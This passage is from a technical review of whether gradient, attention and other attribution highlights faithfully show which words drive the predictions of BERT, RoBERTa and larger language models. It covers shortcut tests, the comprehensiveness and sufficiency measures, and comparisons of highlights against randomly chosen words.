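The pattern in the last row was associated with about ten times the odds of a contradiction, the strongest association of the ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the data contain this pattern but the classifiers don't use it. Their evidence that the classifiers don't use it is weak, and it would be fairer to call the test inconclusive. They had only 27 edited examples, and they calculate that the test had just a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. The average fall of 7.4 points is also more than twice their threshold and larger than the fall for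 a pattern they confirmed.

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa on three other patterns is better supported, because the same edits had a clear effect on BERT and little on RoBERTa. Each result held in three training runs, but all the runs used the same edited examples, so they don't show whether a new set of edits would produce the same results.

BERT's accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' test rose from about 52% to as much as 65% after retraining with methods that reduce its reliance on the confirmed patterns. RoBERTa started at 74% and gained about 4 points. These gains suggest that at least some of the confirmed patterns had been causing errors on new kinds of text.

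### A classifier with no confirmed shortcuts

For sentiment, the task in Rahimi and Jain's survey, the edits confirmed none of the five patterns tested in BERT for short film-review sentences and none of the eight for IMDB reviews. Removing a pattern changed the probability by less than one percentage point on average.

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because the patterns were lists of words like "terrible" and "excellent", which are sound reasons for a sentiment label. They also suggest that the classifier had learned to ignore these words, but the test does not show that. The edits had to preserve the opinion, so GPT-4o would have had to replace "terrible" with something else negative or leave other criticism in the review. The classifier may have used "terrible" before the edit and "dreadful" after it. The result shows only that the classifier didn't need those words when the rest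 of the text expressed the same opinion.

This also doesn't show that the classifier had no shortcuts. The known IMDB shortcut, explicit ratings such as "3 out of 10", was not among the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava selected for these reviews. An edit can only test a reason that a person or a method has already suggested. A gradient highlight might have helped here, since a rating consists of visible words and gradient length was good at finding short combinations of tokens in BERT.

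By contrast, in a large collection of online comments labelled as toxic or acceptable, the edits confirmed all ten selected patterns for both classifiers. Removing religious terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points in one training run, and removing racial or ethnic terms lowered it by 48.5. These figures overstate the effect of each pattern, because the edits often removed several patterns at once. When the researchers targeted one pattern at a time, they confirmed nine of the ten for BERT.

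These results depend on the edits leaving the correct label unchanged. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 did, including 49 of the 50 from the online comments.

Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" caused the largest fall, 66.8 points. *UNMASK* lists these among the spurious patterns, but an insult is usually good evidence that a comment is toxic. If the comments were still toxic after the edit, BERT was relying too heavily on insults and missing abuse expressed in other words. Someone who saw "idiot" highlighted in a toxic comment would probably think BERT had a good reason for its prediction, and would discover this weakness only by testing it on the comment without the insult.

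## Tests that remove or keep the highlighted words

When a classifier has no planted shortcut, researchers can still test a highlight by editing the text and checking how the prediction changes. If the highlighted words produced the label, removing them should lower the classifier's confidence, and keeping them while removing most of the other words should leave the label unchanged.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

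ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, made two measures of this kind standard:

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | highlighted words only)

Here p is the probability of the label that the classifier gave the full text. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means the highlighted words are sufficient.

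Take the invented review "The acting is wooden and the last hour drags", with "wooden" and "drags" highlighted, and suppose the classifier responds like this:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The acting is wooden and the last hour drags | 0.95 |
| The acting is and the last hour | 0.60 |
| wooden drags | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so the highlight does well on both. Researchers usually average each score over highlights of several sizes.

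The two measures can disagree when a text repeats its evidence or when the evidence depends on several words together. In the earlier example of a classifier that needs only one of "excellent" and "superb", a highlight on "excellent" alone has a sufficiency of 0, which is the best result, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is a failure. In "not good", a highlight on "not" can do well on comprehensiveness, because removing the word reverses the meaning, but badly on sufficiency, because "not" alone gives no information about the film.

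### Masking words in order of their scores

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues compared attribution methods on three tasks and three kinds of network, training each network five times. To measure faithfulness, they masked the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, and calculated the area under the network's performance curve. A small area means that performance fell quickly, as it should if the top-scoring tokens mattered most.

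They combined faithfulness with four other measures, including agreement with human annotators. A gradient-based method came first in seven of the nine combinations of task and network, and LIME in the other two. They concluded that gradient-based explanations were the best overall, but this group included several variants, and the plain gradient came first in only two combinations.

The faithfulness results for BERT are less uniform (lower is better):

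| How the words were ranked | Sentence pairs | Tweets | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 56.5 | 49.3 |
| Length of gradient | 38.0 | 39.3 | 49.1 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 57.0 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 42.2 | 59.0 |

Gradient length was far better than random on the two collections of short texts. The dot product was no better than random on short texts and worse on long ones, which fits its poor results with planted tokens in BERT. As in those tests, the dot product scores kept their sign, so taking their absolute value might have worked better.

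No method clearly beat random scores on the long reviews. The test set had only 199 of these reviews, and the result for gradient length varied by about 9 points between training runs. The first step also masked a tenth of the text, which is dozens of words in a long review, so the test provides little information about the five or ten words a reader would see highlighted.

In 2018, Feng and colleagues had instead removed the words rated least important first. Atanasova and colleagues note that models stayed confident after losing most of the text, even when the few remaining words looked like nonsense to people. Such a fragment would get an excellent sufficiency score. The model might really rely on words that mean little to a person, or it might give confident answers to odd fragments because nothing in its training discouraged it.

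### What the altered text does to the result

This ambiguity affects every test that removes words. Removal can leave a fragment such as "The acting is and the last hour", which is unlike anything in a normal training set. Huang and Chan (2026) explain in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a model may not process such a fragment the way it processes a full sentence. Its confidence may then fall because the text is broken rather than because important words are missing.

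Researchers can replace words instead of deleting them, but then the choice of replacement affects the outcome. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed this with a BERT classifier for short film-review sentences. They compared three attribution methods:

- Leave-one-out is the word omission method described earlier, which works by deletion.
- Marg replaces a word with others that BERT considers likely in that position.
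- HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding, a blank token.

Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE, and each method scored highest on the test that most resembled its own procedure. When they deleted the 20% of words that each method ranked highest, the probability fell by an average of 0.541 for leave-one-out, 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. When they replaced those words with likely alternatives, Marg narrowly beat leave-one-out, by 0.391 to 0.378, and HEDGE was last again. HEDGE came first when they replaced the words that each method rated unimportant with padding.

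Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method. A test that deletes one word at a time is the leave-one-out method, so it measures how closely another method agrees with leave-one-out. They conclude that researchers should not use removal tests to rank attribution methods.

That is too strict for some purposes. If deleting "wooden" changes a label, the change is a fact about the classifier, and a developer may want a highlight that predicts it. But it is misleading to present the result as faithfulness in general. None of the three methods uses gradients, so the experiment doesn't show which modification would favour a gradient highlight.

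### Highlights compared with equally many random words

Removing almost any words from a short text can lower a model's confidence, so a large fall means little without a comparison. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, a preprint from March 2026, compare each highlight with random sets of the same number of words from the same text. They use a keeping test and measure how much of the prediction survives:

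share kept = (s(kept words) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

where s is the model's score for the predicted label. They illustrate it with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie":

1. The full phrase scores 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text scores 0.50, so the phrase adds 0.28.
2. The highlight marks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With every other word deleted, the score is 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text.
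3. The share kept is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%.
4. They repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of words. If the highlight beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%.

Another version of the test replaces the unhighlighted words with words from other reviews, excluding any replacements that signal a label. The phrase becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61, and the share kept falls to 39%. The win rate for the same highlight is now 68%.

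That highlight came from attention weights. When Basu and Chakraborty computed gradients for the phrase with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, the top-ranked word was "a". Its win rate was 0%, whether they deleted the other words or replaced them. They found the same in three more phrases, where "a" or "uses" ranked above words such as "heartfelt" and "funny".

A highlight wins only if it scores strictly higher than the random draw, so ties count as losses. This slightly penalises highlights in very short texts, where some random draws will repeat the highlighted words. Five words make only ten possible pairs, so a randomly chosen pair would win about 45% of comparisons on average instead of 50%. When four words out of 20 are highlighted, the effect is negligible.

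The main experiment used seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each instructed to classify the text. The highlight was the top 20% of tokens. The table gives win rates with deletion for 500 short film-review sentences from SST-2 and 500 long IMDB reviews.

| Model | Gradient, short | Gradient, long | Attention, short | Attention, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.0% | 42.6% | 60.6% | 44.0% |
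| LFM2 | 41.8% | 54.0% | 45.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 42.4% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 46.0% | 47.4% | 53.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 55.4% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 94.9% |
| Mistral | 47.4% | over 70% | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40.5% | over 70% | 62.2% | 84.6% |

On short sentences, gradient highlights fell below 50% for five of the seven models. Most of Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals extend 4 to 6 points either way, so gradients are probably worse than random for LFM2, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek, and close to random for the other four. On long reviews, gradients clearly beat random words for four models. Across all four English tasks, which also include topic labels and sentence pairs, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method fell below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients.

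Basu and Chakraborty attribute most of the low rates to large gradients on function words at the start of a sentence, but they don't explain why these words get large gradients. One possible reason is that in models of this type, each word affects only the processing of later words, so a small change to the first word can affect how the model processes the rest of the sentence.

These figures may not apply directly to a classifier like the one in Rahimi and Jain's survey. These models generate text in response to a prompt, and the prompt's wording affects the results. With five different prompts for the same short sentences, GPT-2's accuracy ranged from 52% to 74%, and the win rate of its gradient highlights ranged from 46% to 65%. Basu and Chakraborty also don't say how they reduce each gradient to one score per word, a choice that determined whether the method succeeded or failed in BERT.

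Their appendix includes BERT, which is closer to the survey's RoBERTa. On short sentences, the top gradient words apparently kept 39% of the prediction, against 62% for LIME and 49% for integrated gradients. The gradient words showed no statistically significant advantage over random words on any sentence, but the test may have been too strict to detect one. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and if the correction for multiple tests covered all 500 sentences, none could count as significant unless at least 50 reached that minimum.

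On long reviews, the order reversed. The gradient kept 52% of BERT's prediction, the most of the four methods. It significantly beat random words in 57.4% of reviews, while LIME and integrated gradients did not do so in any.

Atanasova and colleagues found nearly the opposite for BERT, with good results on short texts and none better than random on long ones. Repeated evidence may explain this. A long review usually contains many words of praise or complaint, so keeping a fifth of the text can preserve the label, while masking the top words leaves plenty of evidence behind. In a short text, masking one or two important words can change the label, but keeping only those words may not preserve it. The two teams also used different texts and different ways of altering them, so this explanation needs a direct test.

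### Good at keeping, poor at removing

Huang and Chan ran both kinds of test on newer language models in January 2026. They set each word's embedding to zero at random, with a probability that depends on its attribution score. Deleting a fixed number of words would have required an arbitrary cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted words.

They first found a fault in an earlier version of this procedure. A method that gives high scores on average keeps more of the text, so it does better in the keeping test whether or not it scores the right words. On IMDB reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and simple gradients kept 21. Huang and Chan therefore raise every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that all the methods keep the same expected share π of a text's m words:

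(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

They then average the results over values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. Higher is better in both tests:

| Model and texts | Keeping: gradient | Keeping: random | Removing: gradient | Removing: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, short | 0.577 | 0.549 | 0.290 | 0.312 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long | 0.568 | 0.551 | 0.399 | 0.412 |
| Mistral 7B, short | 0.443 | 0.317 | 0.374 | 0.466 |
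| Mistral 7B, long | 0.479 | 0.401 | 0.489 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, short | 0.630 | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.308 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.165 | 0.182 |

Simple gradients beat random scores in five of the six keeping tests but in only one of the six removal tests. The pattern was similar for the two smaller models when Huang and Chan deleted whole words or added them back. Repeated evidence could explain a tie in the removal test, but not a result below random. Sentiment may also be an unfavourable case for simple gradients, since they beat random scores in both tests when the same two models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage.

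The good results for keeping words on SST-2 seem to contradict those of Basu and Chakraborty, whose gradient highlights mostly did worse than random words on the same collection. The amount of text kept may explain the difference. Basu and Chakraborty kept 20% of the tokens, while Huang and Chan averaged over nearly the whole range of amounts and found that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. Highlighting half a review is of little use to a reader, and tools normally highlight only a few words. Both experiments give reason to doubt that gradient highlights that short are better than random ones in models of this type.

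### Faithful highlights and convincing ones

If highlights that match human judgment also tended to be faithful, people could recognise a faithful highlight by their own sense of which words matter. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, in which annotators marked the words that justify each label. For each text, they measured the highlight's overlap with the marked words and its win rate against random words. For gradient highlights, the correlation between the two was −0.018 in GPT-2, 0.019 in DeepSeek and 0.012 in Mistral, none significantly different from zero.

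The test covers only three models and one collection, and it could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.14. GPT-2 is also a poor choice because, with the standard prompt, it labelled 31% of the pairs correctly, about the same as guessing among three labels. There was therefore little reason to expect its predictions to depend on the words that annotators marked. The results for DeepSeek and Mistral are stronger evidence.

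Highlighted words can match human annotators' choices better than chance without being the words that matter most to the model, as the figures of Atanasova and colleagues show. On long film reviews, BERT's gradient lengths matched the annotators' choices more than twice as well as random scores did, with an average precision of 0.188 against 0.079. Yet masking the words with the longest gradients reduced BERT's performance no more than masking random words did.

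A highlight that conflicts with human judgment can still be accurate, because the model may not use the words a person would. Ju and colleagues trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. BERT chose the same answer in 64.0% of all cases, and in 68.4% of the cases it had originally answered correctly. For many of these unchanged answers, a faithful highlight would leave the question almost unmarked.

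A method that does well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency may still not show people what they want to know. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2026, first submitted in October 2025), Sun, Atanasova and colleagues built cases in which they knew where an answer came from. For example, a model has learned that a football club has its headquarters in Newport, but is given a passage that places them in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", it used the passage. A useful highlight should help people tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory.

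Knowing the five highest scores that integrated gradients gave to words in the passage reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used by only about 9%, compared with about 20% for masking one token at a time. Sun and colleagues call the integrated gradients result surprising because the method scores well on faithfulness tests, although they also suggest that the methods that did better here tend to be more faithful. In their abstract, they extend the criticism to gradient-based methods in general, but they did not test simple gradients.

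They also examined cases in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but none of the top five highlighted tokens was the answer. In about a third of the cases with short passages, the highlights fell on punctuation or on words such as "The".
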